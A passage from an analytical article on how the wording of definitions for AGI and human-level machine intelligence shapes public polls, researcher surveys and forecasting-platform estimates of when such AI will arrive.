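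The consistency figures come from her list of successful ratings and from a comparison with two later versions of the scheme. In *Classifying AI Systems*, an online summary of the study, Aiken and Dunn write that these versions more than doubled the share of consistent and accurate ratings compared with ratings made without the rubric. One version reached 44%, so the share without the rubric must have been below 22%, or no more than six out of 30.

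Random guessing would have been right about 29% of the time, averaging one in four for autonomy and one in three for impact. People who had read the definitions but couldn't see the rubric did only 14 percentage points better.

The evidence that the rubric helped is reasonable but not overwhelming. A one-tailed test is easier to pass than the usual two-tailed test. Ten ratings from one person are also not independent, because someone who misunderstands "autonomy" will probably misjudge several systems. The rubric also came with a reminder to use it, which may have had its own effect.

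The claim about doubling is less certain. CSET tested the later versions in December 2020 on 179 other people. By then it had changed the set of systems and added worked examples and an attention check. It had also shortened the definitions in the two-rating versions. Any of these changes could have improved the results.

In the December round, two randomly assigned groups saw the same definitions of autonomy under different labels. One group chose from "significant", "some" and "minimal", and the other from "action", "decision" and "perception". The second group rated more systems consistently, but individual accuracy was similar in both. If the same holds for AGI, the label may matter less once people see a definition.

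### Applying this to AGI

Pollsters should put the definition on the same screen as the question. A pollster who defines AGI at the start of a survey and asks about it ten questions later relies on respondents' memories, as CSET did with the group that had no rubric.

Even then, AGI is likely to be harder to judge than CSET's systems. With the best of the two-rating versions, people judged impact correctly 73% of the time but autonomy only 48%. It seems easier to see what would happen if a system went wrong than to say what it can do unaided, and whether AGI exists depends on what machines can do. CSET's respondents also had a description of each system, while someone asked whether AGI exists has to recall the relevant systems and may never have heard of the most capable ones. Aiken found no significant difference in accuracy between people who said they were familiar with AI and people who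 said they weren't, so knowing more about AI may not help.

Respondents also brought in ideas from outside the text. One CSET system scored the quality of digital face photographs, and developers of facial recognition used the scores to help judge an image's reliability. In the December round, 64% of those who rated its effect on people said it posed a risk to fundamental human rights. Aiken suspects they were thinking of wider worries about facial recognition. Similarly, a respondent who associates AGI with the end of humanity could read a dry definition about tasks and still answer as if the question were about a dangerous machine.

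There is also no agreed set of correct answers about which systems count as AGI. CSET measured accuracy against the judgement of experts, usually three to five for each system, but Aiken considers accuracy the weaker of her two measures because the experts sometimes disagreed. In one case, 76% of respondents rated a drug-research tool's autonomy as medium, while the experts had settled on low. A pollster asking about AGI could measure only whether respondents agree with one another, and they might all agree on a reading the pollster didn't intend.

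### Researchers who share criteria but not conclusions

Even if people agreed completely on what a word means, they could still disagree about whether it applies to machines. *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how much, using a survey of 303 researchers in fields such as language technology, machine learning and neuroscience. The survey ran from November 2024 to January 2025 and recruited respondents through mailing lists and social media. Respondents picked the criteria that mattered to their own use of the word "intelligence" and said which of them current language-model systems lacked. Most of the criteria came with a short definition.

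| Criterion | Relevant to "intelligence" | Lacking in current systems |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | 86% | 54% |
| Adaptability | 83% | 55% |
| Reasoning | 83% | 59% |
| Knowledge acquisition | 79% | 44% |
| Problem solving | 74% | 32% |
| Planning | 70% | 58% |
| Consciousness | 35% | 63% |
| Embodiment | 23% | 53% |

Only 29% agreed that current systems were intelligent. Those systems are now almost two years old, and the result doesn't measure opinion about AGI, since a person can call a chatbot intelligent without calling it general.

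The criteria for intelligence hardly varied between groups of researchers, but the groups disagreed about whether current systems were intelligent. About 77% of senior researchers said that they were not, while about 56% of students said that they were. If the two groups had disagreed only because they meant different things by "intelligent", they should have chosen different criteria, so supplying a definition would probably not have made them agree.

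Højer and colleagues defined reasoning as "logical inference", without saying how much of it a system needs or how reliable it has to be. A student and a professor could give the same answer with very different standards in mind. Højer and colleagues acknowledge that they can't be certain everyone understood the criteria the same way. A definition of AGI made up of such words would move the ambiguity from "AGI" to "reasoning", where readers of the poll are less likely to notice it.

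Some answers also suggest that even specialists don't always apply a printed definition. The survey explained embodiment as "being situated in a physical environment". ChatGPT has no body, yet 47% did not mark embodiment as lacking. Some may have skipped it because they didn't consider it a criterion of intelligence. Others may have overlooked the explanation or interpreted it loosely.

Another 86 people started the survey but didn't finish. Many left after the background questions, just as the questions about intelligence began. Højer and colleagues suggest that even interested researchers find it hard to specify what they mean by "intelligence". People abandon surveys for other reasons too, but if Højer and colleagues are right, that is a reason to supply a definition, which spares respondents that work.

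### When the definition decides the answer

A pollster can easily define AGI in a way that leaves respondents nothing to judge, so that the percentage who say it exists mostly reflects the pollster's choice of definition. If AGI means software that can discuss many subjects, anyone who has used a chatbot has to say yes. If it means software that can do everything a person can, anyone who can name one skill that software lacks has to say no.

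This objection applies only where people agree about the facts. The researchers were split 59 to 41 over whether current systems lacked reasoning, so a question about reasoning would still have measured a disagreement. A lopsided result can also be informative if the aim is to find out whether the public thinks AI has met a particular standard. It becomes misleading when a newspaper reports that 80% of people believe in AGI without giving the definition.

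The clash between a supplied definition and the meaning respondents already have in mind is harder to avoid. Many of Public First's respondents expected an AI as smart as a human to feel emotions, and 35% of the researchers Højer surveyed counted consciousness as relevant to intelligence. To accept a definition that mentions only tasks, such people must set aside something they consider essential. Some will do so while answering, but others will answer no because they believe the machine feels nothing, and the pollster will record this as a judgement about its abilities.

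The simplest solution is to drop the label. If a pollster describes the abilities and asks whether any AI has them, respondents can't fall back on a prior meaning of "AGI". But the poll then doesn't measure how people use the term. The Sentience Institute wanted to learn this when it left its three labels undefined, so supplying definitions would not have suited its purpose.

For most other purposes, a definition is worth including. It won't make everyone interpret the question the same way, but it narrows the range of interpretations and lets readers see which one the pollster meant.

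### Testing a definition of AGI

To find out what a definition does to answers about AGI, a pollster could divide a sample at random into three groups and ask each whether the thing in question exists:

- The first group sees only the label "AGI".
- The second sees the label with a definition above the question, on the same screen.
- The third sees the definition without the label.

Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of adding a definition. Comparing the second and third would show whether people's earlier understanding of "AGI" still affects their answers after they are given a definition. If people adopt the definition, the second and third groups should give much the same answers.

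The pollster could then check whether people had read the definition by asking them to pick out what it required. Discarding those who get this wrong would spoil the balance that random assignment creates, because the first group has no equivalent test and would keep its careless readers.

Including people who skip the definition in the comparison dilutes its measured effect. Suppose the definition changes the answers of those who read it by 12 points, but only half the people shown it read it. The difference between the groups is then 6 points, just below the 6.2 points that chance alone can produce with 500 people in each. To detect an effect four times out of five, a pollster needs about 270 people per group if the effect is 12 points and about 1,090 if it is 6.

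A change in the percentage would still not show whether the definition had reduced confusion. If the share saying yes moved from 40% to 50%, the public would look more divided, even if everyone now understood the question the same way. To measure confusion, the pollster could follow the main question with factual ones, such as whether any AI can write a working computer program or learn an unfamiliar job. People who agree on all of these may still disagree about AGI because they mean different things by it, but they should disagree less often when given a definition.

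## Which human and which tasks the definition sets as the standard

A definition of human-level AI has to specify which human the machine is compared with. A machine may think better than a toddler years before it thinks better than a surgeon, so this choice alone can change a respondent's answer from yes to no. The definition also has to specify how many of that person's tasks the machine must do, whether physical work counts, how much the machine may cost, and whether several systems may share the work. Some poll questions also name a judge, such as a majority of experts, to decide whether a machine meets the standard.

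### Definitions side by side

Grace and colleagues have used their definition of HLMI since 2016. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe wrote a looser definition for their 2018 survey of US adults, described in the Centre for the Governance of AI's *High-level machine intelligence*. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, gave machine-learning researchers a similar definition in 2019. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, used no label and asked about percentages of paid work.

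The other definitions in the table come from forecasting projects. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a group of specialists, practised forecasters and members of the public who answer new questions every month. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's 2026 definition of AGI. Metaculus has one question about the first "weakly general" AI and another about the first "general" AI. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2023) adapted a Metaculus question for its estimates.

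| Definition | Comparison human | Tasks | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, HLMI | "human workers" | "every task" | "more cheaply" |
| Zhang and Dafoe, HLMI (Centre for the Governance of AI) | "the median human (today)" | "almost all tasks that are economically relevant today" | no condition |
| Zhang and colleagues, human-level machine intelligence | "the median human paid to do that task" | "almost all tasks (>90% of all tasks)" of economic relevance | no condition |
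| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, no label | "a typical human" | 50%, 90% or 99% of tasks that "humans are currently paid to do" | no condition |
| LEAP, AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) | "90th percentile professional human employee" | at least 90% of "economically useful non-physical tasks" in every mainly non-physical occupation | "no more than 5x the cost" of human labour |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | "typical college-educated human" | a list of tests, including exam maths and a video game | no condition |
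| Metaculus, general AI | people taking part in a Turing test | a list of tests, including one of robotics | no condition |
| Samotsvety, AGI | a top-5% human "who has access to experts" | a Turing test | no condition |

A program on sale today that did all desk work, such as drafting contracts and keeping accounts, better than nine in ten professionals would meet LEAP's definition, even if it cost three times their wages and couldn't fix a pipe. Its cost and its inability to fix a pipe would each make it fail Grace and colleagues' definition. It would probably also fail both of the "almost all tasks" definitions, because building, nursing, cleaning and driving are a large part of paid work. The program would therefore pass LEAP's test but probably fail Zhang and Dafoe's, even though LEAP sets a much higher bar for the comparison human.

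The definitions therefore don't determine whether LEAP's AGI or Grace and colleagues' HLMI should come first. The experts on LEAP's panel gave a median of 2050 in 2026, and the researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues gave 2047 in 2023. The dates are close, but the groups were forecasting different things in different years, and could disagree a great deal about the technology.

Other pairs of definitions can be ranked by strictness. Grace and colleagues' definition of HLMI requires everything that Zhang and Dafoe's does and more, so it makes sense for respondents to give it a later date. But none of these surveys varied the cost condition on its own, so nobody knows how many of the extra years come from the words "more cheaply".

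Older surveys are harder to place in this order. As Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarise them, Seth Baum and colleagues asked 21 people at a 2009 conference on AGI about "human-level" AI, and most expected it in the coming decades. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom collected 170 answers about HLMI in 2012, with a median of 2040 for even odds. More than 40% of those answers came from groups devoted to AGI, which gave the earliest dates. Grace and colleagues' 2016 survey used the same abbreviation and gave 2061. Differences in the definition and in who answered could both have contributed to the 21-year gap. Zhang and colleagues knew of 19 surveys on human-level or high-level machine intelligence and AGI, and note that the definitions varied.

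### Better than whom?

From 16 to 20 July 2026, YouGov asked 1,110 US adult citizens whether AI can currently think better or worse than the average person. 33% said better, 25% about the same and 29% worse. The other 13% gave none of these answers.

Based on these answers, 58% of Americans (33% + 25%) think AI has reached human level if that means at least as good as the average person, but only 33% do if it means better than the average person. The 25% who rate AI as equal to the average person would answer yes to the first question and no to the second without changing their minds. Survey definitions differ on this point too. Gruetzemacher's respondents had to imagine AI working "at or above" the level of a typical human, whereas Grace, Zhang and LEAP all required it to do better than people.

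YouGov then changed the person. AI's lead, meaning the share who said it thinks better minus the share who said worse, was 45 points over the average toddler, 40 over an elementary school student, 27 over a high-school student, 4 over the average person, 2 over a computer programmer and 1 over a college professor. For some of the comparisons YouGov's article also gives both shares:

| Compared with | AI thinks better | AI thinks worse | Lead |
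|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 51% | 17% | +34 |
| Donald Trump | 52% | 19% | +33 |
| JD Vance | 43% | 19% | +24 |
| Kamala Harris | 45% | 22% | +23 |
| Barack Obama | 37% | 27% | +10 |
| The average person | 33% | 29% | +4 |
| The average college professor | 30% | 29% | +1 |
| Neil deGrasse Tyson, astrophysicist | 23% | 27% | −4 |

All these answers come from one poll, so neither the sample nor the date can explain the differences. But the smallest leads may be due to chance. For 33% against 29% in a simple random sample of 1,110, the standard error of the lead is

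√((0.33 + 0.29 − 0.04²) / 1,110) ≈ 0.024, or 2.4 points.

YouGov's stated margin of error, 4.0 points, is about 1.36 times what the simple formula gives for this sample size. Scaling the standard error by the same factor gives 3.2 points, so a lead must exceed about 6.3 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The poll therefore doesn't establish that Americans rate AI above the average person or below Tyson.

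The lead falls from 45 points for a toddler to 4 for the average person, as expected, since an adult is a stricter standard than a child. Surprisingly, it hardly falls any further for a professor. Perhaps respondents took thinking to mean common sense, which professors don't necessarily have more of, or perhaps they gave both comparisons the same quick answer. Either way, a pollster who replaced "the average person" with a highly educated one might see little change in the public's answers, although the new wording would matter a great deal to a specialist who takes the definition literally.

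Naming politicians can also bring partisanship into the answers. AI led Democrats by 13 points and Republicans by 15, but the average person by only 4. If respondents were judging ability alone, these figures would imply that Americans outside the two parties are much smarter than those in them. YouGov's explanation is that supporters of each party mark down the other side more than they mark up their own. Democrats were also more likely than Republicans to rate AI above Trump and Vance, while Republicans were more likely to rate it above most of the other public figures. A named person is a precise standard only if respondents agree on how well that person thinks, and the 52% who put AI above Trump were judging Trump at least as much as AI.

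### Better at what?

The kind of task mattered as much in the same poll. 44% of Americans told YouGov that AI is better than people at answering questions that require factual knowledge, and 18% said it is worse. For complex reasoning the figures were 33% and 28%, and for creativity 25% and 37%. AI's 26-point lead on factual knowledge became a 12-point deficit on creativity. Respondents asked about thinking in general have to decide for themselves how much each kind of task should count.

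A definition can also specify how to combine the tasks, and requiring success at "every task" is very demanding. In August 2025, YouGov asked Americans how capable AI was at ten tasks compared with people who do them professionally. The table shows five of the ten tasks and combines the "much better" and "somewhat better" responses.

| Task | AI better | About equal | AI at least equal |
|---|---|---|---|
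| Translating languages | 42% | 23% | 65% |
| Creating software | 29% | 24% | 53% |
| Conducting scientific research | 24% | 20% | 44% |
| Driving cars | 16% | 15% | 31% |
| Conducting therapy | 11% | 14% | 25% |

Suppose YouGov had asked whether AI equals professionals at all ten tasks. If respondents answered consistently, at most 25% would say yes, because only 25% think AI equals therapists. If AI had to be better than professionals at all ten, at most 11% would say yes. But if AI only had to equal professionals at one or more tasks, at least 65% would say yes, because that many think it equals translators. The same people with the same opinions could therefore produce a figure of at least 65% or at most 11%, and both would be correct answers to the question asked. Adding a task to an "every task" definition can lower the share saying yes but never raise it, and the result depends most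 on the tasks people rate AI worst at.

Gallup (2026) found that Americans increasingly see AI as comparable to people at tasks ranging from driving a car to giving medical advice, but still rate it worse at every task in the poll. Respondents to YouGov's July poll put AI well ahead of people on factual questions. The two results are compatible because recalling facts and driving cars are different skills. The choice of tasks is the most likely reason for the difference, but the polls also used different samples and questions.

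### The last 9% of tasks

Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked the same respondents about increasing shares of human tasks. In the summer of 2018 they approached people at random at three AI conferences and got 164 complete responses. They defined human tasks as all unique tasks that people are currently paid to do, and pointed out that a job consists of many tasks, so AI might do half of a lawyer's tasks without replacing the lawyer. For each share, respondents gave the number of years until there was a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that AI could feasibly do that share of the tasks.

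For some questions the AI systems could share the tasks among themselves. For others, one broadly capable system had to do them all. The medians for a 50% chance were:

| Standard | Median years from 2018 | Respondents who implied "never" |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of tasks, systems together | 10 | 5 |
| 90% of tasks, systems together | 25 | 6 |
| 90% of tasks, one system | 32.5 | 8 |
| 99% of tasks, systems together | 50 | 15 |
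| 99% of tasks, one system | 50 | 15 |

The 25 and 50 years in the paper's abstract are the figures for AI systems working together. Under that condition, raising the share of tasks from 90% to 99% doubled the wait, moving the median date from 2043 to 2068. A person who reads only "almost all human tasks" could take that to mean either 90% or 99%.

The wait for 99% must be longer than the wait for 90%, but the size of the gap is less certain. Respondents saw the thresholds in ascending order, and someone who has just written "25" for 90% may pick the next round number that feels big enough. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also excluded answers of more than 5,000 years, which they read as "never", from the numerical analysis. More people gave such answers for 99% than for 90%, so excluding them probably made the gap look smaller than it was.

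Requiring a single system, rather than allowing several, added 7.5 years to the median at the 90% threshold and nothing at 99%. A single system is the stricter standard, so it can't be met before the looser one. The medians are consistent with this, but at 90% the mean was 60.6 years for one system and 65.2 for several. A few very large answers can change a mean substantially, which is a good reason to use the medians here.

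The choice of conference had an effect of about the same size. One of the three conferences was devoted to human-level AI, and its attendees gave earlier dates for every standard in the table. For 90% of tasks with systems working together, the regression coefficient was −0.676 on the logarithm of the number of years. Assuming natural logarithms, that multiplies the wait by e^(−0.676) ≈ 0.51, so these attendees expected to wait about half as long as the others. If one poll asked attendees of the human-level AI conference about 90% of tasks and another asked attendees of the other conferences about 99%, the second would give a wait about four times as long. Attributing that whole difference to the definition would overstate the definition's effect by a factor of about two.

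### Why the public gives earlier dates than researchers

Zhang and Dafoe faced this problem when they compared their survey of 2,000 US adults with Grace and colleagues' 2016 survey of researchers. They had asked the adults how likely HLMI was within 10, 20 and 50 years. The Centre for the Governance of AI reports median answers of 54% by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068. When Zhang and Dafoe combined the individual forecasts using Grace and colleagues' method, they found that the public gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2026, whereas the researchers had given a 50% chance by 2061.

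The public's definition was looser, so part of the 35-year gap may be a reasonable response to it. Zhang and Dafoe suspected that the definition did not explain the gap, because they thought the gap was too large to come from a difference between these levels of intelligence. They also said they had found similar results when they tried Grace and colleagues' definition on another sample of Americans.

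The second reason is weak. In their pilot survey, run on Mechanical Turk in July 2017, the definition referred to computer systems with "the intelligence of an average human being", able to complete tasks "as successfully as the average human can". That is a much lower standard than "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The pilot's respondents gave a median probability of 44% for ten years ahead, 62% for twenty and 83% for fifty. This suggests that Americans were optimistic under two fairly loose definitions, but it doesn't show what they would have said about a strict one. The pilot's definition was, if anything, the looser of the two, yet its respondents gave lower probabilities. Because the samples and years also differed, this isn't evidence that definitions have no effect.

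Gruetzemacher's results also weaken the first reason. If experts add 25 years to their forecasts when the standard rises from 90% to 99% of tasks, different definitions could in principle explain much of a 35-year gap.

A survey by Toby Walsh better supports Zhang and Dafoe's conclusion. It put the same question about HLMI to two groups of experts and to readers of an article about a poker program's victory. The median year for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2065 in one expert group and 2061 in the other, at least 22 years later than the readers' median of 2039. The readers were volunteers and don't represent the general public, but their answers show that a large gap can arise without two different definitions.

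In 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked 289 researchers about machines that do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median human paid to do them. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of such machines by 2060. Grace and colleagues' 2016 survey used a stricter "every task" definition, and its responses, re-analysed with the same method, gave a 50% chance by 2058. If nothing else had changed, the looser definition should have produced an earlier date. Either researchers paid little attention to the wording, or their expected dates moved later between the surveys by enough to cancel its effect.

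Zhang and colleagues could check for slippage because they showed the strict definition again to people who had taken part in 2016. Among the 49 whose answers they could match, the combined forecast moved from 2062 to 2076, which would fit the second explanation. In 2019, then, the combined forecast was 2076 under the strict definition and 2060 under the looser one, a 16-year difference in the expected direction. But different people answered each version, and with only 49 in one group, the 14-year slippage was not statistically significant. On this evidence, the choice of definition could shift forecasts by anything from almost nothing to a couple of decades.

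A split-ballot experiment that gave half of a public sample Zhang and Dafoe's definition and the other half Grace and colleagues' would show whether the looser wording explains the public's near-term dates. If both halves gave dates in the near future, the explanation would instead be that the public is optimistic or pays little attention to definitions.

### Two questions on Metaculus

In late July 2026, the median Metaculus forecast was August 2028 for the first weakly general AI and October 2032 for the first general AI, just over four years later.

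A weakly general system must complete a list of tasks that a typical college graduate would find easy. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* mentions solving the math section of the SAT, the US college entrance exam, from a picture, and exploring all 24 rooms of the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The list also includes a Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as human in conversation. One system must do all of this and be able to explain how it works, so an exam solver bundled with a game player wouldn't qualify.

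General AI also has to be one system, but the tests are harder. The Turing test is adversarial, which Samotsvety explains as meaning that the judges genuinely try to unmask the machine. The system also has to pass a robotics test, which may make this definition harder to satisfy than one based on remote work, because 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that robotics lags behind other parts of AI. The same review finds the rules too easy in one respect, because they don't require a system to pursue goals over long periods or have new scientific insights. On this view, a machine could pass every test and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

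Harder tests justify a later date, and they are the most likely reason for the four-year gap because both forecasts come from the same site on the same day. But the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the criteria. People choose which questions to answer, so the roughly 1,800 forecasters on one question and 1,900 on the other are not exactly the same group, and it is unclear how many of them have read the rules.

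The gap also changes while the rules stay the same:

| Time of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | 5 years 8 months |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 | 4 years 2 months |
| Undated | September 2027 | November 2030 | 3 years 2 months |

The October 2025 figures come from the Metaculus question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), and those in the last row come from Metaculus's undated list of questions. Between October 2025 and July 2026, the forecast arrival of weakly general AI moved ten months further away, while that of general AI moved eight months closer. New evidence or new forecasters must account for these changes, so the harder tests don't add a fixed number of years to the forecast.

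Forecasts have changed much more over longer periods. When The Decoder wrote about the weak question, the median forecast was January 2026, compared with October 2042 about a year earlier and 2050 in early 2020. The shift of more than 16 years in about twelve months was four times the gap between the two questions in July 2026. Comparing one Metaculus question from one year with the other from the next would therefore provide no useful evidence about the effect of definitions.

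Forecasts also depend on who answers. 80,000 Hours suspects that Metaculus attracts people who are unusually interested in AI. In 2022, another project gave the Metaculus definition to 33 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting political events. Their median forecast was a 25% chance that AI would meet it by 2048. Since the definition was the same, it can't explain their caution, which may reflect their temperament, the fact that they answered before ChatGPT was released, or both.

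### "It exists" or "most experts agree that it exists"

Forecasting questions differ in who decides whether a machine has met the standard. On Metaculus, a public demonstration, a credible statement by the developers, or a majority vote of a committee of the question's author and two AI experts can settle the question about general AI. LEAP asked how likely it was that more than half of its panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in what year this would happen if it did.

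The Forecasting Research Institute asked this question between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The median expert gave the event an 80% chance of happening and, if it did happen, a 25% chance of it happening by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave it an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047 if it happened.

The 2050 date for AGI assumes that agreement comes before 2100, and the median expert saw a one-in-five chance that it wouldn't, so it would be wrong to report simply that experts expect AGI in 2050. Multiplying the two medians gives a 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% chance of agreement by 2050, though this is only a rough guide because they summarise separate answers. For even odds overall, the conditional probability must be 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%. That is halfway between the 50% for 2050 and the 75% for 2065, so the year is about 2057 or 2058.

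The other mistake is to treat a question about when a panel will agree that a system qualifies as a question about when such a system will exist. An expert who expects a qualifying system in 2040 but thinks the panel will take six years to agree that it qualifies should answer 2046. Agreement could also come too early, if the panel mistakenly accepted an impressive system that fell short of the definition. The question about agreement therefore requires a forecast of both the technology and the panel's judgment, so it isn't simply a stricter version of the question about existence.

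The institute's post also words the standard in two ways. The main text compares AI with the 90th percentile professional, while a footnote sets a higher standard, outperforming "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Quoting LEAP's 2050 as the date for AI as good as the best humans applies the footnote's standard to answers that the institute presents under the 90th percentile standard.

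Asking experts to predict what other people will say can be useful. A commenter on *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* notes that researchers often use such questions to encourage truthful answers and reduce the pressure to give socially acceptable ones. An expert who would be embarrassed to predict AGI in 2035 may be comfortable predicting that colleagues will believe it has arrived by then. Agreement is also easier to check, because the institute can poll its panel, whereas AGI has no agreed test. The drawback is that readers soon forget the forecasts are about other people's opinions. After criticism from readers, the institute reworded its report on another LEAP question, which had presented forecasts of what panelists would say as plain probabilities.

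The 2022 superforecasters estimated both the probability of AGI under the Metaculus definition and the probability that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. Their median was 25% by 2048 for the Metaculus definition and 20.5% by 2050 for Bostrom's affirmation. Making one demanding philosopher the judge seems to have lowered the probability a little. The difference is only suggestive, because around 30 people answered and there is no way to know which standard Bostrom would apply.

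In autumn 2023, Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center asked a much more loosely defined group a similar question. It invited experts and analysts to take part, and 231 of them said how likely it was that there would be "scientific consensus by 2040 that AGI has been achieved". 45% thought it very or somewhat likely, 49% thought it very or somewhat unlikely, and 6% didn't know.

Those 49% include people who think AGI won't exist by 2040, but they may also include people who think it will exist and that scientists will still be arguing about it. That expectation is reasonable, given how much researchers disagree about whether current systems are intelligent. The center introduces the results with a different question, whether AGI can be designed, tested and "put into wide use globally by 2040". If a system existed in one laboratory in 2035, won general recognition in 2042 and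 came into wide use in 2050, then in 2040 AGI would exist but would not yet be generally recognized or widely used.

LEAP's experts look much more doubtful than Elon's. Their medians imply roughly a 0.8 × 0.25 = 20% chance that a majority of the panel will agree by 2039, while nearly half of Elon's respondents thought a consensus by 2040 at least somewhat likely, even though a consensus is harder to reach than a bare majority. The definitions could explain the difference, since LEAP's is demanding and Elon's center describes AGI only in general terms, as AI that can apply knowledge across a wide range of tasks and domains. The choice of respondents could also explain it. So could the two and a half years between the surveys, although AI advanced so quickly in that time that one would expect the later group to be more confident.

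## All tasks or all occupations

LEAP, Metaculus and Elon University got their forecasts from different people. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts has run four times since 2016, allows a better comparison. In each round, AI Impacts has randomly assigned AI researchers to be asked either when machines will be able to do every task (HLMI) or when machines will be able to do every occupation, which it calls full automation of labor (FAOL). In 2023 the researchers gave even odds of HLMI by 2047 and of FAOL by 2116, even though the two sound like almost the same event.

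### Who answers

In 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 people who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences the year before, and 352 (21%) responded (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017). The 2022 survey went to a random half of the people who had published at the same two conferences in 2021, and 738 took part. In 2023, AI Impacts added four more publication venues and reached 18,459 working email addresses, and 2,778 people (15%) replied.

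The fourth survey ran in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, invitations to 19,874 addresses drew answers from 2,052 people, a response rate of 10%. AI Impacts then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580.

Most people invited to each survey didn't take part, and they may have different views from those who did. AI Impacts tries to limit this problem by paying respondents and keeping its invitations vague. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, the 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". A low response rate could still make both dates wrong for the field as a whole, but it is unlikely to explain the gap between them, because nearly everyone decided whether to take part before knowing which question they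 would get.

### How the answers become one date

Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, such as a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. (Half are given the probabilities and supply the years, and the other half do the reverse.) The analysts then fit a gamma distribution to the three points, which gives a smooth curve for that person's probability that the milestone has been reached by any year t. Call the curve for person i Fᵢ(t). With n respondents, the aggregate forecast is the average of their curves:

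F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

The published 50% date is the year in which F(t) reaches 0.5.

When opinion is split, a few changed answers can greatly shift the date at which the average probability reaches 50%. Suppose 48 of 100 researchers are certain that a milestone will arrive in 2060 and the other 52 are certain that it will arrive in 2300. The average probability is 48% from 2060 until 2300, so the 50% date is 2300. If three of the 52 switch to 2060, the average for that year rises to 51% and the 50% date becomes 2060.

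Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 data in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* and found that researchers were split on FAOL. For 2080 and 2100, the probability of FAOL was close to zero on many researchers' curves and close to one on many others. He found no such split for HLMI in any year.

### The definitions and the dates

Under Grace and colleagues' definition, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists once machines can do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers", without human help. The other milestone, full automation of labor (FAOL), arrives "when all occupations are fully automatable", and an occupation counts as fully automatable once machines without human help can do it better and at lower cost than people. Both questions ask respondents to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as being accepted as a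 jury member, and to "Think feasibility, not adoption".

The table gives the 50% dates, with the number of people who answered in brackets.

| Survey | HLMI | FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 (259) | 2138 (97) | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 (461) | 2164 (202) | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 (1,714) | 2116 (774) | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The 2024 dates come from Portfolio, which doesn't say how many people answered each question. The gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates persisted in the fourth survey, though it was the smallest so far. It is harder to tell whether the gap is shrinking, because it grew between 2016 and 2022 and fewer than a hundred people answered the FAOL question in 2016. Over those years the FAOL date moved later by 26 years, while the HLMI date hardly changed.

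The gap is much smaller at lower probabilities. In 2023 the researchers gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 10% chance of FAOL by 2037, ten years later.

Averaging the curves affects the size of the gap but didn't create it. Adamczewski also reports the original answers, before any curve-fitting. These are the medians for the researchers who supplied years in 2023:

| Probability | Years until HLMI | Years until FAOL |
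|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 40 |
| 50% | 20 | 70 |
| 90% | 50 | 100 |

Among researchers who gave probabilities, the median chance of HLMI within 40 years was 50%, while the median chance of FAOL within 50 years was 10%.

### The case for a framing effect

The argument that the gap is a framing effect has five steps:

1. An occupation consists of tasks.
2. Machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can therefore do every occupation better and more cheaply.
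3. So HLMI should not come long before FAOL.
4. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the two groups of researchers should have had much the same expectations.
5. So the wording produced the gap.

If the first two steps are right, FAOL can't come after HLMI. It could come earlier, because some tasks may not belong to any occupation. The researchers' dates would then be in the wrong order as well as too far apart.

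**An occupation consists of tasks.** The FAOL definition supports this by using "the task" to mean a whole occupation when it describes machines that could be built "to carry out the task". In everyday use, though, a task is something one person can hand to another, such as translating a letter. A translator also decides which letters need translating, notices when a client has misunderstood the contract, and later answers for mistakes. These can all be called tasks, and "every task" then covers them, but a researcher picturing a list of separate assignments could easily leave them out.

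Machines that can do every task can do every occupation, if combining tasks counts as a task. Suppose a hospital could buy twenty machines that each did one part of a nurse's job more cheaply than the nurse. It might still need someone to decide which machine a patient needed next. Read literally, "every task" includes that decision, so machines would have to make it better and more cheaply too. On a narrower reading, the hospital could have HLMI and still employ nurses.

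HLMI should not come long before FAOL, since both questions are about feasibility. A delay would make sense if FAOL required employers to buy the machines and replace their staff, but its definition requires only that machines "could be built", which if anything makes it the looser of the two on this point.

**The groups probably had much the same expectations**, because people were assigned to them at random. The gap between their answers is too large to be due to chance. Among those who supplied years, at most 15% of the HLMI group gave more than 50 years for even odds, while at least half of the FAOL group gave 70 years or more. The shares giving more than 50 years therefore differ by at least 35 percentage points. With roughly 860 people in one group and 390 in the other, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about 5.5 points.

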